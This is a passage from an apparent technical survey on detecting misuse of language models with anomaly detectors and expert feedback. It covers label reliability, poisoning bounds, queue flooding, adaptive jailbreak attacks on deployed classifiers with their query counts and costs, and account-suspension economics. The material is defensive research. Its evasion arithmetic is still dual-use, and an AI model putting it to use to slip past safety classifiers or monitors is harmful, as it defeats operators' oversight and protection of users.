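A small test set can leave it unclear whether the new version of the detector is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version catches 45 of 50 attacks in one family and the new one catches 40, missing six that the old one caught and catching one that it missed. If the two versions were equally good, at least six of those seven changes would still be losses about 6% of the time. With ten times as many attacks and the same proportions, the result would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

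The harmless cases should include some that resemble the new attack on the surface. If the attack used role play, for example, the operator should also test the detector on ordinary role play, because it may have learned to block the style along with the tactic. The operator should also recalibrate the threshold before comparing versions, because a version that gives higher scores to everything would otherwise appear to have better recall.

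The operator can then run the new version in the background on live traffic, without letting it block anyone. Suppose the old version flags 1,000 conversations, the new one flags 1,200, and 900 appear on both lists. Experts can focus on the 300 that only the new version flagged and the 100 that only the old version flagged. Comparing the versions this way takes much less expert time than a random audit, but it can't reveal attacks that both versions miss.

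Some updates are easier to reverse than others if problems appear after release. The operator can restore the old weights of an ensemble, remove the matrices LoRA added, or delete entries from a memory or reference set. The operator can't remove the effect of one bad label from a fully retrained network, and so has to go back to a saved copy or train again without that label.

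## Wrong labels and manipulated feedback

The detector learns from whatever the experts decide, and real experts make mistakes and disagree with one another, unlike the simulated experts in many tests of these methods. Attackers usually can't change a label, but they can influence which conversations the detector and the experts see.

### How often annotators agree

Percentage agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers usually report kappa,

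κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which annotators agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often they use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts read 1,000 flagged conversations, each marks ten as attacks, and four of those are the same. They agree on 98.8% of the conversations, but chance alone would give 98.0%, so κ is only 0.39. They agreed on just four of the 16 conversations that either of them called an attack.

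Agreement also varies with the kind of attack. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators judged whether responses to nine sets of prompts were safe under a published policy. The average κ was 0.79, but it ranged from 1.0 on two sets to 0.48 on prompts from the Puzzler jailbreak method, where all three agreed on only 64% of cases. On a set of human-written jailbreaks, κ was only 0.53 even though all three agreed on 92% of cases. κ would be this low if about 94% of the labels were in one category, because annotators would then often agree by chance.

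A review queue can contain cases that are hard to label. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) selected prompts that a set of classifiers rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful, much as an uncertainty rule would. The original dataset marked 70% of them as adversarial. Agreement between people who labelled the same prompt as safe or harmful was κ = 0.55. The new human labels matched the dataset's original labels on 72% of prompts, and most of the mismatches were on adversarial prompts. The cases whose labels could improve a classifier most therefore also have the least reliable labels.

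The annotators used a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", and most of their disagreements were by one point. Ferrao and colleagues reduced the scale to two labels for training. An operator could keep all four points and give doubtful verdicts less weight.

Practice somewhat improves agreement between experts. In *ReasoningShield* (2025), three experts labelled 50 practice cases and discussed their disagreements until their agreement (κ) had risen from 0.71 to 0.80. On the two datasets they then labelled, κ was 0.72 and 0.75.

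### Unusual, harmful and successful

Annotators also disagree when they have to answer several questions with a single label. The operator needs to know whether a conversation is unusual, whether the user wants something harmful, and whether an attack got past the safeguards.

| Conversation | Unusual | Harmful aim | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an obscure file format | Yes | No | No |
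| Well-known jailbreak, which the model refuses | No | Yes | No |
| New tactic that works, tried on a harmless question | Yes | No | Yes |
| New tactic that produces malware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Published datasets use different rules to label jailbreak attempts. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators read the request and the response together but scored only the safety of the response, so a refused jailbreak counts as safe. This rule suits a study of how often attacks succeed. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, counts a jailbreak attempt as an unsafe prompt even if its harm categories alone would make it safe, which suits a guard that has to recognise attempts.

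Confusing whether an attack was attempted with whether it succeeded can damage the detector. If an expert labels a refused jailbreak "safe" because the answer was harmless, and the operator adds every safe conversation to the reference set, the detector will treat the tactic as normal. The reference set should contain only conversations without an attempted attack. Knowing whether an attack succeeded helps the operator decide how urgently to respond.

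### What astronomers call an anomaly

Two astronomy projects that used expert feedback on real survey data both found that experts disagree about what counts as an anomaly. In *SNAD*, Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) distinguish outliers, which an algorithm ranks as statistically unusual, from anomalies, which interest a scientist. In one of the project's studies, 68% of the outliers were artefacts. In another, experts inspected 2,100 outliers selected by AAD, which uses feedback to reweight a detector, and found 104 objects that looked like supernovae.

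The SNAD team calls the definition of an anomaly "expert-dependent" and "task-dependent". A supernova specialist may overlook something odd in the light of a pulsating star that a specialist in those stars would notice, and an expert on malware might likewise miss a new kind of fraud. The team also used its false alarms to improve the detector. It trained a classifier on labelled artefacts and gave the classifier's output to the detector as an extra feature. This greatly reduced the number of artefacts among the outliers where they were most common.

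Fink, a service that processes alerts from a sky survey, sends experts its ten most anomalous candidates every night. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a public version in which volunteers give a thumbs up for an anomaly or a thumbs down for a normal object. By January 2026, 31 volunteers had given 1,533 reactions, and most classes of object had received both kinds. Dwarf novae, stars with repeated outbursts, were the most common class among the objects marked as anomalies and among those marked as normal.

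Eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that pass in front of each other, were the only class that had enough reactions and that everyone called normal. After retraining with AAD, most of them dropped out of the top-ranked candidates, so the detector can learn a consistent label. However, the comparison appears to have used the objects the volunteers had labelled, so it doesn't show how well the correction works on new ones.

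The Fink team plans separate models for individual experts, which makes sense for astronomers with different interests. The operator of an AI system usually has one policy for everyone, so its experts have to settle their disagreements and write down the rule they used.

### Labels from experts and from language models

A language model can label far more conversations than people can. The table compares how well language models agree with people to how well people agree with each other. The results come from Ferrao and colleagues and from two benchmarks of how models behave with users, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) and *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026).

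| Source | Judgement | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response broke a given rule (90 cases) | 89%, κ 0.76 | 87%, κ 0.71 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Whether a description of the user's intent was accurate (100 cases) | 80%, κ 0.60 | 74%, κ 0.48 |
| *Beyond Social Pressure* | Whether a model held its position (30 cases) | κ 0.40 | κ 0.41 to 0.47 |

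The models agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But none of these tasks involved recognising a new attack, and people barely agreed with each other on the last one.

Results on jailbreaks are less consistent. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, compared Llama Guard's verdicts with human ones. They agreed on 93% of responses from Llama 3.1-8B (κ = 0.83) and 79% of responses from Qwen3-8B, where κ was only 0.12. An operator who had checked Llama Guard's labels on only one model's responses would have badly misjudged their reliability on the other's. Automated judges also disagree with each other. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), κ between pairs of judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and each judge was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm.

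Checking only how often a model uses each label can hide such errors. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), eight people labelled sentences from models' written reasoning, with agreement (κ) of 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used their labels as examples to annotate 56,931 sentences. As evidence of consistency, the paper reports that the model used each label about as often as the people had. But two annotators who each mark 10% of sentences as harmful could mark entirely different ones.

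A model's mistakes are also more likely to repeat. If experts misjudge one conversation in 20 at random, they will mislabel about two of 40 conversations that use the same new tactic. If the tactic misleads a model, the model could mislabel all 40, and a guard trained on those labels would learn to let the tactic through, as in self-training. An operator could have two different models sort the queue, then have experts review the cases where the models disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

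### Second readings, workload and delay

Even a small error rate produces many false attack labels when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, the daily queue held 63 attacks and about 1,000 harmless conversations. An expert who is right 95% of the time would correctly label about 60 of the attacks but mislabel about 50 harmless conversations as attacks, so nearly half of the attack labels would be wrong.

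If a second expert reads those 110 cases and makes independent errors at the same rate, about 57 real attacks and two or three false ones remain. The second reading takes about nine hours at five minutes a case. Reading every case three times, the minimum in *Aegis2.0*, would require 33 people a day instead of eleven, but it would also catch more of the three attacks that the first expert called harmless. Those missed attacks matter if the operator adds harmless cases to the reference set. Giving a second reading only to the cases chosen for that set would take less work.

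*Aegis2.0* shows how much work careful labelling takes. Twelve annotators produced 86,736 labels, more than 7,000 each, and a separate team audited 10% to 15% of each batch.

Each additional reading also delays the update. If a tactic appears in ten conversations on its first day and doubles daily, it will have appeared in 30 conversations after two days and 310 after five. Long gaps between updates did little harm in Piet and colleagues' tests with human labels, but the attacks in their data changed slowly. Delay can also bias the labels, because experts settle easy cases first. The operator should leave undecided cases out of training instead of treating them as harmless.

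### How many inputs it takes to move "normal"

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data or labels from which a detector learns. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker could shift a simple detector just by sending it inputs. The detector stores the mean c of *n* normal inputs and flags a new input x if ‖x − c‖ exceeds a fixed radius r. It updates c only with inputs it accepts. They analyzed the worst case, in which the attacker knows the detector and its data, and each input has the largest possible effect.

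An accepted input is at most r from the centre. If the detector keeps all its data, the *k*-th new input has a weight of 1/(*n* + *k*) in the mean, so it moves the centre by at most r/(*n* + *k*). After *i* inputs, the distance moved, measured in radii, is at most

D_i = Σ_{k=1}^{i} 1/(n + k) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Solving for *i* gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1). With 10,000 reference inputs, moving the centre by one radius takes at least 17,183 inputs, or 17,184 if the terms are added exactly.

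A detector that keeps every input adapts more and more slowly to real changes in use, so an operator may prefer a reference set of fixed size *n*. If each new input replaces an average one, the weight of a new input stays at 1/*n*, and the largest possible distance is D_i = i/*n*.

| Distance moved | Inputs needed if all data are kept | Inputs needed if each replaces an average one |
|---|---|---|
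| 0.5 radii | 6,487 | 5,000 |
| 1 radius | 17,183 | 10,000 |
| 2 radii | 63,891 | 20,000 |
| 3 radii | 190,855 | 30,000 |

In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the distance still grew in proportion to the number of inputs when each new input replaced the stored input most similar to it, even though this keeps the set varied. With many features, the distance grew faster than when each input replaced an average one.

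### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

The table assumes that every new input comes from the attacker. On a busy service, ordinary conversations keep pulling the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the inputs, each new input pushes the centre away by an average of ν/*n* radii, while ordinary inputs pull it back by (1 − ν)D/*n*. The two effects balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

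The expected distance never exceeds this value, however long the attacker continues. With 5% of the inputs, the limit is 0.053 radii, with 20% it is 0.25, and moving the centre by a full radius takes half of all inputs. An attack remains detectable if it lies further outside the boundary than the limit. (A later version of Kloft and Laskov's paper prints this condition the wrong way round.)

In tests with recorded web requests, 20 known attacks on web servers lay much closer than one radius, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. By the formula, an attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to hide them. (The paper's text gives this range as 5% to 20%.) In a simulation of one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

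Therefore, 17,183 inputs is not a realistic safety margin. At a distance of 0.058 radii, an attacker who supplied all the new inputs would need only about 600 to shift a reference set of 10,000. Nobody has published comparable distances for jailbreaks, and fluent jailbreaks may already lie inside the boundary. The bounds also apply only to detectors that measure distance from a single centre.

Expert feedback also removes one of the model's protections. Kloft and Laskov's detector flags inputs more than one radius from the centre and never learns from them, which limits how far any single input can move the centre. When an operator adds false alarms to the reference set, the detector learns from these distant inputs. One that lies five radii out moves the centre five times as far as the limit allows. Rechecking the expert's label would not reveal the problem, because the conversation may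 really be harmless and the label correct.

An attacker can also dominate the review queue more easily than the whole service. To account for 5% of the total, the attacker would need 500,000 of the service's 10 million daily conversations but only 50 of 1,000 reviewed cases. The operator can limit this effect by giving a small weight to false alarms added to the reference set and by drawing most of that set from a random sample of traffic.

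### Flooding the queue

An attacker can also try to make the detector useless by provoking false alarms. Kloft and Laskov call this a "red herring" attack and warn that enough false alarms could lead an operator to switch the detector off, but they do not analyze it.

Suppose 10,000 odd but harmless conversations join the 1,063 in the queue, and experts still have time to read only 1,063. If they choose at random, they will read about six of the 63 attacks. If they start with the highest scores and the harmless conversations score higher than the attacks, they may read none. Raising the threshold to reduce the workload would also let more attacks through.

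Grouping similar cases and reading a few from each group removes much of the junk if the junk is repetitive. The operator can also cap how many cases each account adds to the queue. If the 10,000 conversations come from 100 accounts, a cap of three leaves 300 of them, and experts would read about 49 of the attacks. If they come from 10,000 accounts, the cap removes none of them. The operator should still record the total number of alarms, because a sudden increase may be a sign of an attack.

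Attackers can also manipulate feedback through user reports. A group of users could report harmless conversations as attacks, or complain that the system was wrong to refuse a real attack. The operator can treat reports as suggestions for what to review and let only an expert's verdict change the detector.

### Protecting the feedback loop

Capping the number of examples each account can add to the reference set limits ν, the attacker's share of the set, which determines how far the attacker can move the centre. If each account can supply only one example in 10,000, an attacker needs 500 accounts to reach 5%. New accounts may be cheap, so the cap works better when it applies to groups of linked accounts. The cap also leaves heavy users underrepresented in the reference set, so their activity may trigger more false alarms.

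Waiting before the detector learns from new data gives the operator time to look for suspicious patterns. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably. A delay doesn't stop a patient attacker unless someone uses the time to check the data. During the delay, people using a newly launched feature also continue to set off false alarms.

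The most useful check is a trusted test set that the feedback loop can't change. As the centre moves, some ordinary inputs fall outside the boundary, and the detector stops learning from them, which weakens the pull back. Kloft and Laskov therefore stop the updates and restore a safe version if the false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The bound then becomes

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

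With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the earlier limit of 0.053.

They set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.1% and chose a limit of 0.5%, measured on a test set of 500 requests. Three false alarms would exceed that limit, and a fresh sample of 500 would contain at least that many about 1.4% of the time even if the true rate were still 0.1%. An operator would want a much larger test set. The operator should also measure the rate on the test set rather than on live alarms, because otherwise anyone could stop the detector from learning by sending enough odd conversations.

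A trusted set of only harmless conversations can't reveal every kind of damage, because poisoning that widens the definition of normal lowers false alarms instead of raising them. The set therefore also needs confirmed attacks, including some that score just above the threshold. It must grow as new tactics appear, and each addition needs a separate check.

Second reviews protect against careless or dishonest reviewers as well as honest mistakes. In the benchmark that scored only responses, cases with large discrepancies went to a second round of human review. The operator can also mix cases with known answers into the queue to measure each reviewer's error rate. Neither precaution helps if the labels are correct and the attacker has only influenced which cases the experts see.

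Rolling the detector back to a saved version limits the damage when the other measures fail, but only if that version predates the poisoning, which may have begun months earlier. Restoring an older version also discards what the detector has since learned about real attacks. The operator can recover most of that by storing the account, reviewer and date with every label, then repeating the updates without the suspect labels.

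## What changes when attackers study the detector

Attackers who can't corrupt the data or the labels can still change their attacks. An adaptive attacker tries something, checks whether the system reacts, and adjusts the next attempt. Some attacks will get past even a well-calibrated detector with flawless labels.

### Attacks that look ordinary

Even a very harmful attack gets a low anomaly score if all its measured features are typical. For example, a fraudster and an accounts department could use exactly the same words to request a draft payment reminder.

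Let P be the distribution of the measured features in harmless conversations, and Q their distribution in one attacker's conversations. For any rule that flags a share f of harmless conversations,

recall ≤ f + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of feature values. If f is 0.1% and the distance is 5%, recall can't exceed 5.1%. If the distance is zero, the rule flags attacks and harmless conversations at the same rate. The operator can measure more features, such as account history, but the attacker may learn to imitate those too.

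Pooling conversations helps only if the attacker's traffic differs from ordinary traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied campaigns in which many accounts jointly collect a model's answers to copy it. Suppose that, in any week, there is a probability π that some group of ordinary users behaves exactly like the campaign. A test with a false alarm rate of α then detects the campaign with probability at most α/π. If α = 1% and π = 20%, the chance of detection is at most 5%.

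Even if the campaign differs only slightly from ordinary groups, the operator can eventually detect it. The best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where D measures how much evidence a typical week of the campaign provides. For α = 1%, this is 9 weeks if D is 0.5 and 92 weeks if D is 0.05.

### Learning from normal data alone

In practice, the operator doesn't know Q in advance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that if OOD inputs may have any distribution, no method that trains only on normal data can be guaranteed to approach the lowest error its type of model allows.

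When normal and OOD inputs overlap, the best way to classify the overlap depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one region of the feature space contains 10% of harmless conversations and every conversation that uses a new tactic. If attacks make up a share α of traffic, accepting the region causes an error rate of α, while flagging it causes one of 0.1(1 − α). Flagging is therefore better only when α is above about 9%. The training data contain no attacks, so a method can't learn from them which choice is right.

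Fang and colleagues found that even without the overlap, standard fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length form a finite set, but it is so large that the guarantee probably has little practical value. Their 2024 paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends the impossibility results to AUC, so the problem isn't just the choice of threshold.

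These theorems concern methods that must work for every distribution in a very broad class, so they don't show that a detector will fail on a particular service, where attacks may be easy to separate from normal use. Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable, and conclude that different situations need different algorithms. Expert labels change the problem too, because the theorems assume that no OOD examples are available for training, although labels on old attacks don't reveal the distribution of the next attack.

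### Detecting compared with classifying

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting these inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier.

Suppose a detector labels an original input x correctly. For every altered version within a distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

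1. Run the detector on the altered input. If the detector accepts it, return the label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and return that label.

The search will succeed, because x is within ε/2 of the altered input. Every point in the search area is within ε of x, so any label the detector gives there is correct.

Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors for images. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector claimed 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best classifier known at the time reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

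The theorem doesn't prove that detection is impossible or even computationally hard. The search in step 2 is usually infeasible, so a practical detector could exist without a practical classifier. The theorem also requires a limit on how far an attacker can change the input, measured with a proper distance metric, but someone writing a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt. For conversational systems, the reduction is therefore mainly a reason to distrust impressive results from tests in which the attacker didn't adapt.

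### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to argue that filtering prompts can be computationally intractable, meaning that no filter can do it in feasible time. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

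The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't. The theorem therefore depends on three assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.
- The filter is significantly faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because an operator with an equally capable filter could use the filter in place of the untrusted model.
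- The model is one that they constructed for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

Two further theorems cover all polynomial-time filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key. Filtering the output can also be intractable, even for a filter that runs longer than the model, if the harm in an answer is hard to recognise.

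The theorems show that no general method can produce a fast, reliable filter for every possible model. They don't prove that filtering fails for any particular existing model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that lack access to the model's internals. Mahalanobis scores on the model's activations and the linear probes in Anthropic's two-stage system have that access, so the main theorem doesn't cover them. It leaves open whether they withstand adaptive attackers.

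### The record against adaptive attackers

The experiments are more discouraging than the theory because they involve real detectors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that adversarial examples were much harder to detect than researchers had thought. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%. Four of the twelve were stand-alone detectors, and attacks succeeded against them at rates from 71% to more than 90%. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), Davies and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) report that an automated attack found jailbreaks that worked across many questions against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. They therefore recommend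 batch-level monitoring.

Most detectors in earlier sections have no comparable test. In the experiments described there, nobody adapted the attacks to the detectors in this table.

| Detector | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|
| Self-trained guard and active monitoring (Piet and colleagues) | Public jailbreaks and two existing automated methods |
| T3 | Public collections of harmful text |
| Guards with anomaly scores on MOOD | Fixed sets of conversations |
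| Contrast scores (Hua and colleagues) | Datasets absent from training |
| Persist-3 and SR-DKW | Recorded prompts from eleven attack methods |
| AdaptiveGuard and MAAG | Existing jailbreak methods |
| *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test* | One existing jailbreak collection |

The "adaptive" in the last row means that the statistical test adjusts to the data. AISI recommends batch-level tests as the remedy, but this one has only been shown to detect a fixed set of jailbreaks.

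Nasr and colleagues do see a use for detectors, which are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated attacks. The recall figures in earlier sections are not estimates of what the same detectors would catch once attackers know about them.

### How detection raises the attacker's costs

A detector that misses most attempts can still make attacks harder, because most attackers need many attempts to find something that works, and each one risks detection. If each attempt has an independent probability p of detection, the chance that n attempts all go unnoticed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that 50 attempts all go unnoticed is only 7.7%.

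The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, as the table shows for the same 5% average detection rate.

| Situation | Chance that 50 attempts stay unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 5% chance of detection | 7.7% |
| The same, but experts read only half of the flagged cases | 28% |
| The attacker's tactic is equally likely to have a 10% chance of detection per attempt or none | 50% |

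In the last row, the misses are correlated. If the detector can't recognise a tactic, fifty attempts give it no better chance of catching the attacker than one does. Real attackers would do better than 50%, because they can switch tactics when they are caught until they find one that the detector misses.

New accounts also weaken the argument. Suppose the attacker makes ten attempts from each of five accounts. The chance that nobody notices any of the attempts is still 7.7%, but the attacker loses only two accounts on average and can continue with the other three. Detection hurts the attacker much more if the operator can use one caught account to find the others or to recognise the tactic.

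Making it hard to search for attacks on the live service doesn't help if the attacker can search somewhere else. Anyone can download an open guard model and try millions of prompts on it without leaving a trace in the operator's logs. An operator who uses such a guard can still keep the anomaly detector's reference set and thresholds private, which forces the attacker to test that part of the defence on the live service.

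Khilar's study provides some evidence that attackers gain less from extraction campaigns that are harder to detect. Its monitor detected simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, at a false alarm rate of about 2%. When campaigns imitated ordinary traffic more closely, the best version of the monitor detected them in 50% to 96% of weeks, and no version detected the least conspicuous campaign. Khilar then trained a small model on the answers from each campaign. The campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model at most 42% as much as an easily detected one did.

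That figure comes from one small model and 3,000 queries per campaign, and copying a model differs from jailbreaking it. The attackers also controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test window. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both well calibrated and effective.

### Using several detectors and giving less feedback

If two detectors each miss 30% of attacks, together they miss 9% if their misses are independent and 30% if they miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that both miss, so the combined miss rate on a fixed test set underestimates the miss rate against such an attacker.

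Leong tested using a second classifier to check the first and raising an alarm when the two disagreed. In a small experiment, an attacker with full access to both classifiers defeated them on 11 of 20 prompts. On five of the 11, at least one classifier had failed to score the prompt as unsafe from the start. Leong suggests choosing a second classifier that the attacker hasn't optimised against, but hasn't tested whether changing it regularly would help. Nasr and colleagues also bypassed combinations of detectors. As in a two-stage system, detectors that use different kinds of evidence are less likely to miss the same attacks.

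Another approach is to give users less information about the detector's output. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. Hiding the score makes it harder to search for a prompt that gets through, but AISI's attack needed only whether the system had blocked each prompt.

A user whose prompt is blocked inevitably learns that it was flagged. If the anomaly detector sends the conversation to a review queue instead, an attacker can't tell directly which attempts it flagged. Even if the operator suspends the account days later, the attacker doesn't know which of several hundred prompts caused the suspension. But a silent flag doesn't prevent the harm in that conversation. Operators could block the clearest cases immediately and review the rest silently, but honest users would find it harder to challenge an unexplained suspension.

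### Acting on accounts

AISI's attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's system, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. In the OpenAI test, AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account suspended. The result therefore shows that the classifier was vulnerable, but it doesn't show that an ordinary user could have run the same search unnoticed.

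The cost of replacing accounts determines how much suspensions help. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) divides an attacker's cost into parts that also apply here:

cost = c_detector + ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action.

The attacker pays c_detector once to prepare, then takes N actions using accounts that can each take m actions. If the operator suspended each account after 200 queries, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts to make 660,000 queries. Those accounts would add about $500 to the $330 at 15 cents each, or $33,000 at $10 each.

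The lower price is realistic where a phone number is the only requirement. In an example in *Identity Amortization* (2026), an attacker creates 60 accounts for about $5.40 by registering five with each SIM card. A limit of three accounts per number raises the cost to $8.74, or about 15 cents each, and adds no cost for someone with only one account. The calculation leaves out the inconvenience to people with a good reason to keep several accounts. Requiring a verified payment method would cost the attacker more but also exclude some honest users.

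False alarms can also get honest users suspended. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has a 63% chance of at least one. Only 8% of such users would get three or more, but that is still far too many people to suspend without an expert's review.

Thousands of accounts controlled by one attacker may also become easier to notice as a group. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that creating accounts and rotating between them can cause new anomalies. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for these anomalies. It gives every request a suspicion score, groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive, and asks a language model to examine a group when enough suspicious cases have accumulated.

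The monitor detected cyberattacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor. For two months, testers with full knowledge of the system tried to defeat it, and the team used their findings to improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. This is the best evidence here that an attacker's search can reveal the attack. But the streams contained at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, compared with 100,000 in the earlier example of a large service, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

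### Updating faster than attackers can search

A fast update shortens the time in which a tactic works. If an attacker needs S days to find a tactic and the operator needs L days to block it, the attacker has a working tactic for a share

L/(S + L)

of the time. With S = 5, this is 92% if the operator takes 60 days and 29% if the operator takes two.

The formula assumes that each update forces the attacker to start again. If the update blocks only the exact wording, a small change may get around it, and S falls to a few hours. AISI describes its attack as a general search method that can't be removed with a single patch, although Anthropic and OpenAI have developed countermeasures for it. The L days also can't end until the operator detects the tactic, so a tactic that never reaches the review queue could keep working indefinitely.

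### What a fair adaptive test specifies

A claim that a detector withstands adaptive attackers means little without the conditions of the test. At a minimum, a tester should report these:

| Condition | What to report |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether attackers have the detector's parameters, its scores, or only the system's responses, and whether they know how it works |
| Queries | How many attempts they can make, including any on their own copy of the detector |
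| Accounts | How many they have, what a new one costs, and whether the operator suspends them |
| Time | How many days or hours of work they have, and how much computing power |
| Defender's updates | How often the operator can change the detector, and what information the operator has |

The best result to publish is a curve showing how attackers' success rises with their budget. A single rate such as "2% of attacks succeeded" could mean that the detector is strong or that the attackers stopped early. Nasr and colleagues argue against artificially limiting the attackers' computing power, since a defence that fails after a day on rented hardware isn't secure. They also recommend including human attackers. On a selected group of tests, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

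A system with expert feedback should be tested in rounds, because a test against a frozen detector leaves out the operator's ability to learn. Attackers first work against one version of the detector, for example for a week. Experts then review only the cases that would have reached them on a live service, since giving the operator every successful attack would exaggerate how well it can learn. The operator updates the detector, and the attackers continue in the next round with what remains of their budget.

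The attacks also have to remain useful to the attacker. Otherwise, a prompt that has become harmless would count as a successful evasion. Khilar therefore measured what the attacker gained from each campaign. For jailbreaks, people should check the responses, because Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool automated judges too.

False alarms need a fixed limit throughout. Timing also matters, since a flag that comes after the harm is less useful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets a limit on false positives and credits a monitor only if its first flag falls within a defined period around the harmful activity. A monitor that flags the first message of every conversation gets no credit if that period starts later.

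Even a thorough test can't prove that no attacker will beat the detector. If 20 independent teams all fail, the operator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of similar teams would succeed under the same conditions. That estimate doesn't cover a team with more accounts, more time or a better idea, and one successful team can publish its method for everyone else to use.

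## What companies report from deployed systems

Attackers on a live service adapt their tactics, and no one sets them a budget or records every attempt. Much of the public evidence about how operators respond comes from the operators themselves. Anthropic has published several cases in enough detail to trace them from the first sign of misuse to the response, though it often doesn't say which detector flagged the misuse.

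### How Anthropic looks for new misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators work out what the user was doing and how. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies.

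Anthropic says its classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. They also block many low-risk requests that somewhat resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. Access controls, safety training and offline monitoring supplement the classifiers.

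The table shows how much these accounts, Anthropic's case studies, and its paper on Clio reveal about the use of anomaly detection and expert labels.

| Step | Anomaly detection | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifiers | No, they learn from labelled examples of known harms | Findings from investigations feed into updates, but Anthropic doesn't describe the labels |
| Offline analysis | Clio groups conversations without labels, and other methods are not stated | Analysts interpret Clio's clusters |
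| Threat investigators | Not stated for the tools that supply their leads | Yes, investigators judge whether activity is misuse |
| Bug bounties | Not needed, because participants submit attacks knowingly | Language models grade the answers in the published tests |
| Account action | Not stated | Investigators confirm the cases that Anthropic publishes |

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI also filters biology requests in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether an exchange is about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines those that are. The first stage can therefore send an exchange that uses a new tactic to the second without recognising the tactic, provided the subject is still recognisable. Kumari (2026), in *Explained*, reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals and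 can interrupt a response or block a tool call.

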